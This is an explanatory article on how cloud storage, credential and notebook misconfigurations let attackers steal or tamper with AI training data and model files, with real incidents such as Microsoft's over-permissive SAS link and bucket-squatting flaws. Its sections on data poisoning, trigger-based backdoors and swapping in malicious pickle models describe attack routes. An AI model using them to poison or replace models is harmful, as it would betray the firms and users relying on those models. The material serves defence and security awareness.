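# How cloud misconfigurations expose AI training data and models to tampering

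## How AI training data and models are kept in the cloud

Many companies that train AI models rent storage and machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The provider runs the data centres, and the customer chooses settings that control who can read files, change them or run programs. A misconfiguration is a setting, chosen by the customer or left in place, that grants more access than the customer intended. Some misconfigurations let strangers copy files, while others let them change files or run code. Changes to training data or a finished model can affect the answers the model gives its users.

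The example used throughout is a fictional software firm with an ordinary set-up. It has 50,000 old support tickets, each containing a customer's question and a staff member's reply, and it wants a language model to draft such replies. Training a model from scratch would cost far too much, so the firm fine-tunes an existing one, which means training it further on the tickets.

### From support tickets to a working model

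The tickets are first stored in a bucket, a named container for files in cloud object storage. (Azure calls it a container and keeps it inside a storage account.) To get a file, a program sends the file's name, or key, over the network and receives whatever content the bucket holds under that key. The content can be any sequence of bytes, and AWS's *Amazon S3 objects overview* gives a size limit of 50 TB, so a file can hold a single ticket or a whole language model.

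A program can overwrite a file by storing new content under the file's existing key, and the next reader gets the new content. Buckets on Amazon's storage service, S3, keep no earlier copies by default, according to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*. An owner who turns versioning on can recover the old file, but a training job that requests the file by key alone still receives the latest copy, even if someone has tampered with it.

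Next, a data scientist opens the tickets in a notebook, a document in which she writes code in short pieces and runs each piece on a remote machine. The web service that runs the notebook, usually Jupyter, is called a notebook server. She strips out names and card numbers, drops duplicates and saves the cleaned tickets back to the bucket. An attacker who reaches this step can tamper with the data without changing the original tickets. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Labs in the United States, gives the example of a compromised software library that cuts text short as it prepares the data.

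Training runs on a GPU cluster, a group of machines whose graphics processors share the arithmetic. The cluster accepts code through an interface called a job API. When the job reads the training data affects how long an attacker has to change it. On SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for machine learning, a job by default loads the entire dataset as it starts, according to AWS's *Model training*. A change made after the data has loaded would miss that run and enter the next one. SageMaker can also stream data from storage during training, in which case a later change may still affect the current run. Long jobs also save checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which the job can resume after an interruption. Anyone able to overwrite a checkpoint can alter the model partway through training.

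When the job ends, SageMaker packs the final model into one compressed file and copies it to a storage location the customer chose beforehand, according to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output*. The firm uses a second bucket for this. The files stored there are model artefacts, a term for anything training produces or serving needs: the weights (the numbers adjusted during training), the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model handles), configuration and loading code.

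The firm then records the new model in a model registry, a catalogue that lists model versions and where their files are stored but doesn't hold the files itself. For example, MLflow, an open-source tool that many teams use as their registry, keeps descriptions in a database and large files such as weights in object storage, according to its *Architecture Overview*. Someone can therefore overwrite the weights in the bucket without changing the registry entry.

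Finally, a serving machine loads the model and drafts replies for customers. On SageMaker, the deployment settings point to a path in storage. According to AWS's *S3ModelDataSource*, that path can be a single file or a prefix, which is the start of a key. If it is a prefix, every file whose key starts with it becomes part of the deployed model, so an attacker could add files to the model without overwriting any.

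| Place | Who must read it | Who must write to it | What an unwanted write would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bucket | The notebook; the training job | The support system that exports tickets; the notebook | What the model learns |
| Notebook server | Data scientists | Data scientists | The cleaning code, and through it the dataset |
| GPU cluster | Engineers who follow the jobs | Engineers who submit jobs | The training code, or the weights that come out |
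| Weights bucket | Serving machines; the cluster, when it resumes from a checkpoint | The training job | The model that customers use |
| Model registry | Engineers; the deployment program | The training job or a release engineer | Which version goes into service, and from where |
| Serving machine | Customers, and only through the model's replies | The deployment program | The replies themselves |

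Each bucket needs few writers. Only the training job has to write to the weights bucket, and the serving machine doesn't need to write to either bucket. How closely a real set-up matches the table depends on the permissions the firm gives its programs.

### Credentials, roles and the metadata service

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a person or program. The crude way to give a training job access to the ticket bucket is to paste a long-lived key into its code, but then anyone who can read the code has the key. Cloud providers offer roles as an alternative. A role, which Google calls a service account, is a cloud identity that a program runs under. The customer creates the role, sets its permissions (what it may do and to which files), and attaches it to a machine.

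AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, the guide to roles on Amazon's rented virtual machines, states that a machine can have only one role, but many machines can share the same one, and any change to the role reaches all of them. AWS also acknowledges that customers sometimes give a role more permissions than the program requires. Suppose the firm, in a hurry, creates one role that can read and write both buckets, and attaches it to the notebook machine, the cluster and the serving machine. Everything then works on the first try, but an attacker who breaks into any of the three can reach the weights.

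Programs collect their role's credentials from the metadata service, an address inside the cloud machine. The sequence runs like this:

1. A program on the machine asks the metadata service for the role's credentials.
2. The service returns a temporary set, which the provider replaces before it expires.
3. The program signs its request to the bucket with them.
4. The storage service checks the role's permissions and allows or refuses the request.

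Programmers rarely see this process because Amazon's software libraries fetch and use the credentials automatically, as AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains. Google Cloud has a similar service that issues an access token. By default, the token includes every scope the customer specified for the machine's service account.

An intruder who manages to run code on the notebook machine can ordinarily obtain the same temporary credentials as the data scientist's own program. These credentials also work outside the machine, and AWS describes how to use them there for purposes such as testing permissions. Their short life limits the damage from a single theft, but it is little help while the intruder can still request new ones from the machine.

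A valid credential establishes identity, but the role's permissions determine what the thief can then do. AWS's *What is Amazon S3?* states that even someone with valid credentials cannot access a bucket without permission from the owner of the account or the bucket. If the notebook's role could only read and write the ticket bucket, a thief using the notebook's credentials could not reach the finished model.

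### Who is responsible for the settings

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to the provider and security "in" the cloud to the customer. For a storage service such as S3, AWS runs the hardware, operating system and storage platform, while the customer manages the data and sets the permissions. For a rented virtual machine, the customer also handles tasks such as installing the operating system's security updates and configuring the firewall.

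The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the type of service, but customers always remain responsible for their access policies and their data, according to Google Cloud. Microsoft applies the same scheme to AI and advises that only organisations with deep expertise in data science, and in the related security, privacy and ethics, should build custom models. A firm that buys a finished AI assistant leaves most of the work to the vendor. The support-ticket firm has, perhaps without realising it, taken on much of that work itself by running its own buckets, notebook and cluster.

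S3 buckets are private by default, so if a stranger can write to one, it is usually because of a decision the customer made. Google Cloud argues that shared responsibility is demanding for customers because each service has its own settings, the products keep changing, and the best configuration is often hard to work out. Experts make mistakes too. Microsoft's AI researchers published a storage link that gave strangers control over the files behind it.

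Google Cloud also states that most cloud security breaches result directly from misconfiguration. The claim is common in the industry and may well be true, but Google Cloud supports it by citing a Cloud Security Alliance report that ranks misconfiguration third among cloud threats, which doesn't establish what share of breaches it causes.

### Read access and write access

A stranger with read access to the firm's buckets can steal the tickets, which contain customers' problems and perhaps their personal details, and the weights, which the firm spent money and effort to produce. One with write access can tamper with the files in two main ways.

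Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Smith and Ingram describe a simple form, label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on chosen examples, such as marking a harmless sample as malicious. In a more elaborate form, the attacker adds examples with a hidden trigger to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The model therefore seems normal in everyday use. In the support-ticket case, an attacker might edit old replies so that the model answers questions about refunds with a fraudulent phone number.

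Model replacement means overwriting a stored model artefact with one that the attacker has made or altered, so the attack doesn't depend on the firm's training. The replacement takes effect as soon as a serving machine loads it, whereas poisoned tickets have no effect until the firm next trains on them, and even then the model may not learn what the attacker intended.

These attacks can require surprisingly limited permissions. *Becoming the trainer* reports on simulated attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red team carried out for clients. To steal a model from SageMaker, they needed read access to SageMaker and to the storage behind it. To replace the model, they needed write access to the storage but still only read access to SageMaker. A firm that guards its registry but neglects the storage bucket therefore leaves its models exposed. In this demonstration the altered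 file was a pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is loaded, so the team also gained control of the serving machine. Hawkins, whose employer sells security services, shows what an attacker can do with given permissions but does not measure how often real attackers do it.

Read access can also lead to write access, because people leave credentials in files. In one of these exercises, the attacker got into the company by phishing, moved through its network to a data scientist's workstation and took the credentials for an Azure account. The attacker used that account to open a notebook that contained the login for an MLflow server in plain text. Hawkins adds that machines that run training code often hold credentials for other systems, including company data stores, in their environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to each program).

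A single careless backup could let a stranger tamper with the support-ticket firm's model. Suppose the ticket bucket is readable by anyone on the internet but writable only from within the firm. The data scientist saves a copy of her notebook there, with a key to the weights bucket typed into one of the cells. A stranger downloads the notebook, takes the key and overwrites the model. Neither bucket's settings gave the public permission to write, so an audit that listed the ticket bucket as "read-only exposure" would have been accurate but badly misleading.

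### Misconfigurations and software vulnerabilities

A misconfiguration differs from a software vulnerability, which is a bug in the program itself. If a flaw in a notebook server lets visitors bypass the password check, that is a vulnerability, and the server's makers can issue a fix. If the firm using the server has turned the password off, the software is working as designed, and the firm has to find the setting and change it. A company that installs every update promptly can therefore still leave its model open to anyone on the internet.

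Some cases fall between a software vulnerability and a misconfiguration, typically when a program accepts commands without checking who sent them. Security researchers may report this as a vulnerability, while the developers call it a design choice and hold the customer responsible for blocking unauthorized access. This happened with Ray, a program that distributes work across a cluster. Cluster owners who wait for a patch may wait a long time if the developers see nothing to fix.

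### Why AI work is prone to these faults

Neither Hawkins nor Smith and Ingram compared AI teams with other software teams, so it is unclear whether AI teams misconfigure their clouds more often. There are still good reasons to expect problems.

Datasets and weights are often too large to email or to copy for each colleague, so teams keep one copy in shared storage that many people and machines can reach. Permissions tend to widen as teams add collaborators and clusters, and there are few occasions to narrow them again. Because the copy is shared, one altered file can reach everyone who trains on it or builds on it.

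Much of the work is also experimental. A data scientist may start a powerful machine to try an idea, give it a broad role so that nothing fails halfway, and forget about it after getting the result. The machine keeps running with the role attached. Hawkins recommends scheduling automatic shutdowns and deleting machines that nobody needs. These steps would probably help the ticket firm more than most products it could buy.

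Engineers wrote some notebook and cluster tools on the assumption that everyone who could connect was a colleague. That assumption was reasonable inside a closed laboratory network, and it made the tools quick to use. But on a cloud machine with a public address, a single firewall rule can let outsiders connect.

Smith and Ingram write that the AI community focuses mostly on model performance rather than security. This is their judgement, not a survey finding, but they give an example. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models exploited the ability of pickle files to run code. A year later, malicious models that used the same weakness were still appearing there, even though the danger was well known and some protections were in place.

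## Storage buckets that strangers can read or write

A storage service checks each request separately. When a program requests a file from the support-ticket firm's weights bucket, the service identifies the requester, the action and the file, then looks for a rule that allows the request. Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage all work this way. Owners write the rules differently on each service, but on all three they can give access to anyone on the internet.

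### How the service decides

A request to S3 is either signed with someone's credentials or unsigned, and S3 treats unsigned requests as coming from an "anonymous user". Owners write most of their rules in policies. According to AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3*, each rule specifies a resource (a bucket or some of its files), the actions it covers, the person or program it applies to, whether to allow or deny the request, and any conditions. The ticket firm might write a rule that allows the training job's role to store files in the weights bucket. S3 refuses any request that no rule allows, and a rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it.

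AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* gives the order of the checks:

1. If the requester is a user in an AWS account, S3 checks that this account permits the action.
2. S3 checks the rules of the account that owns the bucket. Anyone who wants to list the files needs that owner's permission. For a request about a single file, S3 looks for any rule with which the bucket's owner forbids it.
3. For a single file, S3 also checks the rules of whoever owns that file.

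An outsider with an AWS account can easily pass the first check because they control that account, so keeping strangers out depends on the firm's own rules. On a bucket with default settings, the firm also owns every file, so the second and third checks usually apply the same rules.

Google Cloud Storage groups permissions into bundles called roles. A bucket's owner can grant a role to a user, a group, a domain or, in Google Cloud's words, "the public as a whole".

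On Azure, each storage account has a key that gives access to everything in it. To grant more limited access, the owner can use the key to sign a link called a SAS token, which can restrict the files it covers, the operations it allows, the network addresses that may use it, and its start and end times (Microsoft, 2023). Anyone who has the link can use it within those limits without proving who they are.

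### Settings that let in everyone

The owner of an S3 bucket can open it to strangers with a policy that applies to everyone, or with an access control list (ACL), an older kind of rule attached to one bucket or file. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* describes two ready-made groups that an ACL can give access to. "All Users" means anyone. "Authenticated Users" covers every AWS account in the world, though the name suggests only the firm's own staff.

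Google has the same two options. allUsers lets in anyone on the internet, while allAuthenticatedUsers lets in anyone with a Google account, according to the security vendor BoostSecurity. One insecure configuration BoostSecurity describes gives allAuthenticatedUsers the storage administrator's permissions. An engineer who chooses this may think the login requirement keeps strangers out, but a stranger can get in by opening a Google account.

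The owner of an Azure storage container can let anonymous users read it. Publishing a SAS token on a web page also lets strangers read data, and can let them write it too.

Amazon and Google both offer a setting that overrides such grants. Amazon S3 calls it Block Public Access, and Google Cloud calls it public access prevention. On S3, an owner has to turn off the relevant parts of the setting for both the account and the bucket before a public ACL works, according to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site. The web console doesn't offer write access for everyone through an ACL either, so the owner has to grant it with a command or a program. An S3 bucket that strangers can write to through an ACL is therefore hard to create with a single mistake today, although older buckets may still have grants made when it was easier.

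### Reading, listing, adding and overwriting

Cloud providers let owners grant each operation on a bucket separately, though people often describe a bucket as just "public" or "private". This table shows what each of these common grants would let a stranger do if the owner gave it to everyone.

| Grant | Read a file | List the files | Add a file | Overwrite or delete a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
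| S3 ACL, READ on a bucket | No | Yes | No | No |
| S3 ACL, READ on a file | That file only | No | No | No |
| S3 ACL, WRITE on a bucket | No | No | Yes | Only files the stranger owns |
| Google, Storage Object Viewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google, Storage Object Creator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google, Storage Object Admin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Azure SAS token | If the maker allowed it | If the maker allowed it | If the maker allowed it | If the maker allowed it |

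A stranger who can list the files in a bucket may be unable to download any of them. But if the stranger also has permission to read the files, the list provides the exact names needed to request them.

Permission to add files can be enough for tampering. Suppose the ticket firm lets the public upload screenshots to the ticket bucket by granting everyone Google's Storage Object Creator role. Strangers can't read or change existing tickets, so an audit for leaks would find nothing, but they can add 500 invented tickets with fraudulent replies. If the training job reads every file in the bucket, it will train on those too. Deployments that load every file under a prefix have the same weakness.

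An S3 policy that lets everyone store files also lets strangers replace the owner's files, which WRITE permission in an ACL does not. AWS advises owners not to allow anonymous writes through either one.

An ACL can also grant permission to change the ACL itself. Anyone with that permission on a bucket can give themselves the other ACL permissions, including WRITE, so an owner who checks only for WRITE would miss this risk.

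### The link that Microsoft's researchers published

Microsoft's AI researchers shared open-source image recognition models through a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer. The download link in its instructions was an Azure address that included a SAS token. The security firm Wiz found the address while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the entire storage account, not just the models. The account included 38 terabytes of private files. These included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft confirms the backups and the messages, and says that the two employees had since left and that the account held no customer data.

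According to Wiz's timeline, the link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was set to expire on 5 October 2021. The expiry forced someone to look at the link again, and on 6 October 2021 that person replaced it with one valid for thirty years, until 6 October 2051, perhaps because downloads had stopped working.

The link also granted full control, so anyone who followed the download instructions could overwrite or delete the files. The published models used a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran code. People who trusted Microsoft's repository would then have downloaded those files from the official address. Wiz doesn't report that anyone replaced the models.

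Microsoft discusses what outsiders could read and says an investigation found no risk to customers, but it doesn't mention the write permission or say whether anyone compared the published models with clean copies. Wiz says Azure keeps detailed access logs only if the owner turns them on for each storage account, but neither company says whether the researchers had done that. For a long time, strangers could have changed the models, but the evidence doesn't show whether any did.

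Microsoft rescans the full history of its public repositories for leaked credentials. It acknowledges that this system had already detected this exact link, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause but doesn't describe it. The alert may have looked harmless because the link was supposed to be public, and only a check of its permissions would have shown the problem.

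Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later. It put a new link on GitHub on 7 July, finished its investigation on 16 August and disclosed the incident on 18 September.

### What the link granted and what the task needed

The researchers wanted the public to download some models. The link's fields show how much further they went.

| Field | What the link granted | What the task needed |
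|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole storage account | The published model files, or a container holding only those |
| Permissions | Full control | Read |
| Expiry | October 2051 | A date near enough that someone would review the link |
| Signing key | The account's own key, with no separate way to cancel the link | A link tied to a policy that the owner can cancel |

A narrower scope alone would have protected the backups but left the models open to tampering. Read-only permission alone would have protected the models from tampering, but the backups would still have leaked. A shorter expiry would have limited how long both problems lasted.

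Microsoft generally advises making SAS tokens last an hour or less. That works for a program that can request a new link whenever it needs one, but not for a link printed in public instructions. Wiz's suggestion to keep public files in a separate storage account fits this case better, because a mistake in the link then exposes only files the owner meant to publish. The link would still have to be read-only.

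### Why the account looked private and one link could not be revoked

The storage account's settings showed that it was private, and it did refuse anonymous access. Strangers could still get in through the link because it included a valid signature.

The researchers had used a type of Azure link called an Account SAS. To make one, a user chooses its scope, permissions and expiry in a web browser, which fetches the account key and uses it to sign those choices. The signing happens on the user's own computer, so Azure keeps no record of the link. When someone uses the link, Azure can verify the signature because it has the same key.

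This is convenient, but it leaves administrators with no list of links to check. Logs can reveal a link only after someone has used it. Wiz adds that attackers who have broken into a storage account create such links so they can return later.

Revoking a link is also awkward because Azure has no stored entry to delete, and the link stays valid for as long as the key that signed it. The owner has to replace the account key, which disables every other link signed with it. An owner who isn't sure which contractors and programs depend on those links has a strong reason to delay.

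Azure has types of link that avoid this. A Service SAS can refer to a policy stored on the container, and the owner can cancel the link by removing the policy. A User Delegation SAS uses a key tied to a person's identity and lasts at most seven days. Microsoft points out that owners can revoke access to one container without replacing the account keys, which is true of links tied to a policy. It also says the incident involved no vulnerability in Azure Storage or in SAS tokens. Wiz puts much more blame on the design. The researchers chose bad settings, so this was a misconfiguration, but unwitting mistakes are much more likely to last when the product gives administrators no way to see them.

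Microsoft made a similar mistake with PC Manager, a Windows utility. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes over-permissive SAS tokens that could have let outsiders replace the program's releases. Although the case did not involve AI, it posed the same danger to people who download files from an official address.

### Bucket names that an outsider can register first

Strangers often find a bucket by guessing its name. Researchers at two University of California campuses set up hundreds of decoy S3 buckets, with different names and contents, to see who would look for them. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) reports that uninvited visitors found the public ones by guessing their exact names rather than by coming across their addresses.

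A guessable name does little harm if the permissions are right. It becomes dangerous when software assumes that any bucket with the expected name belongs to its own customer. Bucket names are unique across all customers of S3, and the same is true on Google Cloud, so whoever registers a name first owns it. Security researchers call the resulting attack bucket squatting:

1. The outsider works out what name a cloud service will give to a bucket it creates for the victim.
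2. The outsider registers that name before the victim needs it, and sets permissions that let the victim's service read and write there.
3. The victim uses the service for the first time in that region. The service finds a bucket with the right name and stores the victim's files in it.
4. The outsider reads or changes the files before the service fetches them again.

The victim's own buckets can be perfectly configured throughout, because the files are in someone else's.

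In February 2024 the security firm Aqua Security found that six AWS services used storage buckets whose names an outsider could predict and register first. The firm's *Bucket Monopoly* explains that SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without writing code, named its bucket from a fixed word, the region and the customer's account number. An outsider who knew the account number could register the name in any region where the customer hadn't yet used the service. Any dataset a Canvas user later imported in that region would go to the outsider's bucket, and Canvas would read it back from there, so the outsider could copy or alter the training data.

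The customer's account number offers little protection. AWS doesn't treat these numbers as secret, and people publish them in code. Aqua Security mentions one public list of more than 38,000 valid numbers. An outsider could also register the expected bucket name in every region the victim hadn't used, then wait for the victim to start using one. This is the "monopoly" in the title. AWS had 33 regions at the time.

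Two of the other services prepare data for machine learning. Glue, which cleans and converts data, stored its scripts in a bucket with a predictable name, so an outsider could change the code that processed a dataset. The web console kept showing a cached copy of the original script while Glue ran the altered one, so a data engineer who checked there would not have seen the tampering.

EMR, a service for processing large datasets, had a partial defence. When AWS created the role for a customer, it required the bucket to belong to the customer's own account, so the attack failed. AWS's sample permissions for customers who wanted to create the role themselves omitted that condition, so customers who followed the sample lacked this protection.

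AWS confirmed the SageMaker fix on 25 March 2024. It generally fixed the services by having them choose another name, or ask the user for one, when a bucket with the expected name already existed. An AWS spokesperson told SC Media (2024) that customers didn't need to do anything. Aqua Security tested the attack between its own accounts and names no victims.

That assurance didn't cover the CDK, an AWS tool that sets up cloud resources from code. Aqua Security's *AWS CDK Risk* describes the fault in that tool. AWS estimated that about 1% of CDK users were susceptible, and people who had used version 2.148.1 or earlier had to take action.

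Google's machine-learning platform, Vertex AI, later turned out to have the same problem. In February 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments. An outsider could have used them to steal or poison models and run code in another customer's environment. Google had fixed the flaw in version 1.133.0 of its software library. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that records no exploitation.

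Versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the same library still had the fault in a different function. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, explains that when a customer uploaded a finished model without naming a bucket for the temporary files, the library built a name from the project's identifier and region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

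The attack depended on timing. In Unit 42's test, the library uploaded a 601-byte model to the researchers' bucket. Their program detected the file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds, about a second before Google's service read the replacement. Changing the file after that read would have had no effect, so a person working by hand would almost certainly have been too slow. When the test victim deployed the model, the replacement ran the researchers' code and sent them credentials from the serving machine. Those credentials let them read models from other deployments in their test environment.

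The victim had made no obvious error. The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist and the developer accepted the default name. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) notes that a missing default bucket is common for a project new to Vertex AI in a region. The flaw is therefore a software vulnerability rather than a misconfiguration, although customers who named their own bucket would have avoided it.

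Google added a random string to the default bucket name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. The ownership check is the more robust fix because it works even if an outsider learns the name. Customers have to update the library to get it. The Hacker News reported that Unit 42 saw no attackers exploiting the flaw.

Aqua Security published its findings in August 2024, but Google's library still had this well-publicised type of fault more than a year and a half later. Unit 42 used a language model to search the code and reports that this made days of analysis much faster. Attackers can also use language models to search code, and Aqua Security found many other open-source projects that build bucket names from account numbers.

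### How much storage is public

Recent counts measure what strangers can see or copy, but none establishes how many buckets strangers can write to. That would be hard for an outsider to measure, because the obvious test is to store a file in someone else's bucket, and a careful researcher won't do that without permission.

The largest recent count with a stated method comes from Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections. In *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets*, Zukas (2026) counted 535,480 buckets holding 19.6 billion files on Amazon, Google, Azure, DigitalOcean and Alibaba. More than two-thirds of the buckets were on Amazon. His team queried an existing index, dated March 2026, of buckets whose file lists are open to anyone. They counted file names and types without opening any files.

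This count shows that visitors can list the files in these buckets. Zukas writes that they can "frequently" download the files too, but his team didn't test how often. Many of the buckets may be public on purpose, since companies use them to serve images and other parts of websites. The count doesn't separate AI data from other data, and it leaves out buckets where visitors can't list the files but can download one if they know its name.

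A year earlier, another security firm, Cyble (2025), reported more than 200 billion exposed files across seven providers. SC Media UK's *Widespread Cloud Storage Bucket Misconfiguration Exposes 200B Files* gives the number of buckets as 660,000. That is about ten times as many files as the later survey found, in only about a quarter more buckets. A few enormous buckets or differences between the indexes could account for much of that gap, so the two file counts are not good evidence that exposure fell by 90% in a year. The bucket counts are closer together and probably give a better idea of the scale.

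Some of this read access can lead to write access. Zukas counted 685,047 files whose types suggest that they hold credentials or keys, though he didn't check whether any of them worked. Zhauniarovich, a researcher at TU Delft, and his colleagues scanned public buckets for secrets in configuration files and identified 215 real cases, in which the secrets gave access to infrastructure, internal services and other companies' systems. Each of these cases is much better evidence than one of Zukas's files that a leak could lead to tampering.

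Some exposures are too brief for an occasional scan to catch. In July 2026 the security firm Aryon put the number of short-lived public exposures on AWS at 3,731,699 a year, many lasting only minutes or hours. Help Net Security's *ShutterGap* reads like a company announcement and barely explains how Aryon reached that figure. The figure counts cloud resources that customers shared publicly, which may include many things besides buckets. The AWS guidance quoted in the article concerns snapshots, which are saved copies of disks or databases. Aryon describes the danger as copying, so the figure is about read access. The idea is still reasonable, because a daily scan will probably miss a bucket that the ticket firm opens for twenty minutes to help a contractor.

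That same summer, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone could read an Azure container of files from 302.ai, which sells access to many companies' language models through one service. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the container held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the models' replies. Some logs contained home addresses and birth dates, and others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot.

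Those logs closely resemble the tickets that the fictional firm uses for training. Anyone who copied them could have learned a great deal about the people in them. Cybernews reports only that outsiders could read the files, and it found no evidence that criminals had done so. Its researchers discovered the container on 2 August 2026, first warned the company on 11 August and found the container closed on 8 September. The files may have stayed open for up to four weeks after the warning.

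## Exposed notebooks, the secrets in them and the roles they run under

Even if both of the support-ticket firm's buckets are closed to the public, an intruder can reach the files through a machine that has permission to use them. The notebook server is an obvious candidate because it can read and write the ticket bucket, often holds credentials for other systems, and runs whatever code its users type.

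### How a stranger gets control of a notebook server

Jupyter's client, usually a page in the user's browser, sends the code in a cell to the kernel, a program on the remote machine that runs the code and returns the result. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), a paper that focuses on supercomputing centres, also lists a file browser and a terminal as ways to access the remote machine. In the terminal, the user types commands directly to the operating system.

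A stranger who can open an unprotected notebook server's page can do everything the data scientist using it can. The server is designed to run the code its users enter, so the stranger doesn't need to exploit a bug.

The stranger's commands run under the same user account as the server. If that account is root, the administrator account on Linux, the stranger can change anything on the machine. An ordinary account protects the operating system but does little to protect the data, because the data scientist needs that account to read the tickets and save the cleaned copies.

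Jupyter can ask visitors for a password or a token, which here means a long random string. For a stranger on the internet to walk in, several settings usually have to line up:

1. Someone has switched authentication off, perhaps because colleagues were tired of copying the token.
2. The server listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, which are its connections to different networks. A server that listens only on the machine's internal interface accepts connections from programs on the same machine and nobody else.
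3. The cloud firewall lets any address connect to the server's port.

Each setting may look harmless when someone chooses it. The ticket firm could run a notebook with no password behind a closed firewall for a year without trouble. If an engineer who doesn't know about the missing password then opens the firewall so that a contractor can work from home, anyone can get into the machine.

In Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn*, Matt Muir of Cado Security says he sees more notebooks exposed by mistake than on purpose. A lecturer might expose one deliberately so that students can connect from anywhere.

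The number of completely open notebook servers may be small. Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* mentions a quick query of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, that found about 200 Jupyter notebooks without authentication. Some of those were probably decoys. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of open buckets, but one notebook server can hold the credentials to many buckets.

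### Where the credentials are

Credentials collect around notebooks because data scientists connect to so many things from them, such as databases, storage, model registries and paid AI services.

| Place | How a credential gets there | What an intruder needs to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Code cell | Someone types a password or key to connect to a service | A copy of the notebook file |
| Saved output | A cell prints its settings, and the notebook keeps the result | A copy of the notebook file |
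| Environment variables | An administrator passes keys to the server when it starts | The ability to run code on the machine |
| Configuration files | A developer or a cloud tool saves keys to disk | Access to the machine's files |
| Metadata service | The cloud provider supplies the role's temporary credentials | The ability to run code on the machine |

A notebook file stores code, results and notes together, so a data scientist can delete a key from the code but overlook a copy in the saved output. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* cites a count of about 11 million public notebooks on GitHub. Anyone can download one and search it for credentials without access to the server that produced it.

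Unlike a role's temporary credentials, a password in a cell or a configuration file usually works until someone changes it, which may be long after the firm has closed the notebook server.

### What intruders have done

Permiso's *Cloud Cred Harvesting Campaign* reports that a December 2022 campaign compromised about 50 systems, most of them running public Jupyter notebooks. The attackers used a program that collects credentials from machines rented from Amazon and sends them to the attackers' server. Wiz's *Jupyter Notebook cred harvesting campaign* (2022) counts at least 21 victims with a publicly accessible notebook. Permiso did not know how the attackers got in but suspected flaws in web applications, so the open notebook may have been a coincidence on some machines.

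Most of the detailed evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to watch intruders. *Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) describes a visit to Cado Security's Jupyter honeypot. Someone connected from an IP address in Tunisia, opened the built-in terminal and entered a few commands over 195 seconds, a pace that suggests a person was typing. They checked the processor, tested for root access, looked through the files and downloaded a script.

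The script mined cryptocurrency and installed a rootkit, software that hides other programs, to conceal the miner. It also added a key so that the attacker could return, and it could erase login records. It searched the disk for credential files, including those for AWS and Google Cloud, and sent their contents to the attacker's Telegram account.

Cado had left bait AWS credentials on the machine. Soon after the theft, someone tried to use them to look up the role they belonged to, then stopped, probably after realising they were bait. Bill reports no change to data or models, but the attempt shows that the attacker wanted to move from the notebook into the cloud account.

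Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* describes a campaign, recorded in 2025, with the simpler aim of mining cryptocurrency. The attackers' software ran on Windows and Linux, could mine nine cryptocurrencies and scheduled itself to run again at intervals. They had a parallel campaign against web servers that run PHP, a language for building websites. They seem to have wanted processing power from any machine they could reach, and Cado doesn't report any interest in what the notebooks contained.

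Aqua Security's ransomware case comes closest to tampering. Aqua set up a honeypot that imitated a company's environment and held real notebooks and raw data files. An intruder entered without a password, downloaded encryption tools and pasted in a Python script designed to encrypt every file under a chosen path and then delete itself. The attack stopped early and left no ransom note, so Aqua ran the script in its lab to see the full effect. Aqua suspects that either the attacker was experimenting or the honeypot timed out.

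An intruder who can encrypt the firm's tickets can also edit 500 of them to poison a model, because both attacks need the same access. Encryption makes the dataset unusable, so the owner notices at once, whereas poisoning works only if the training job runs normally.

The best recent records of notebook intrusions concern marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter. In April 2026 its developers disclosed a bug that let anyone open a terminal on the server without logging in. The records show what intruders look for once they have a terminal, but not how often customers misconfigure notebooks, because the intruders got in through a software vulnerability.

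*Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), by the security firm Sysdig, describes an attack on marimo honeypots the firm had set up. The first attacker arrived 9 hours and 41 minutes after the vulnerability was disclosed. After a short test and a look around, the attacker went straight to a settings file that held bait AWS keys, then tried the other files in the directory and searched for login keys. This took less than three minutes. The attacker returned over an hour later to read the settings file again, but never installed a miner or any other program.

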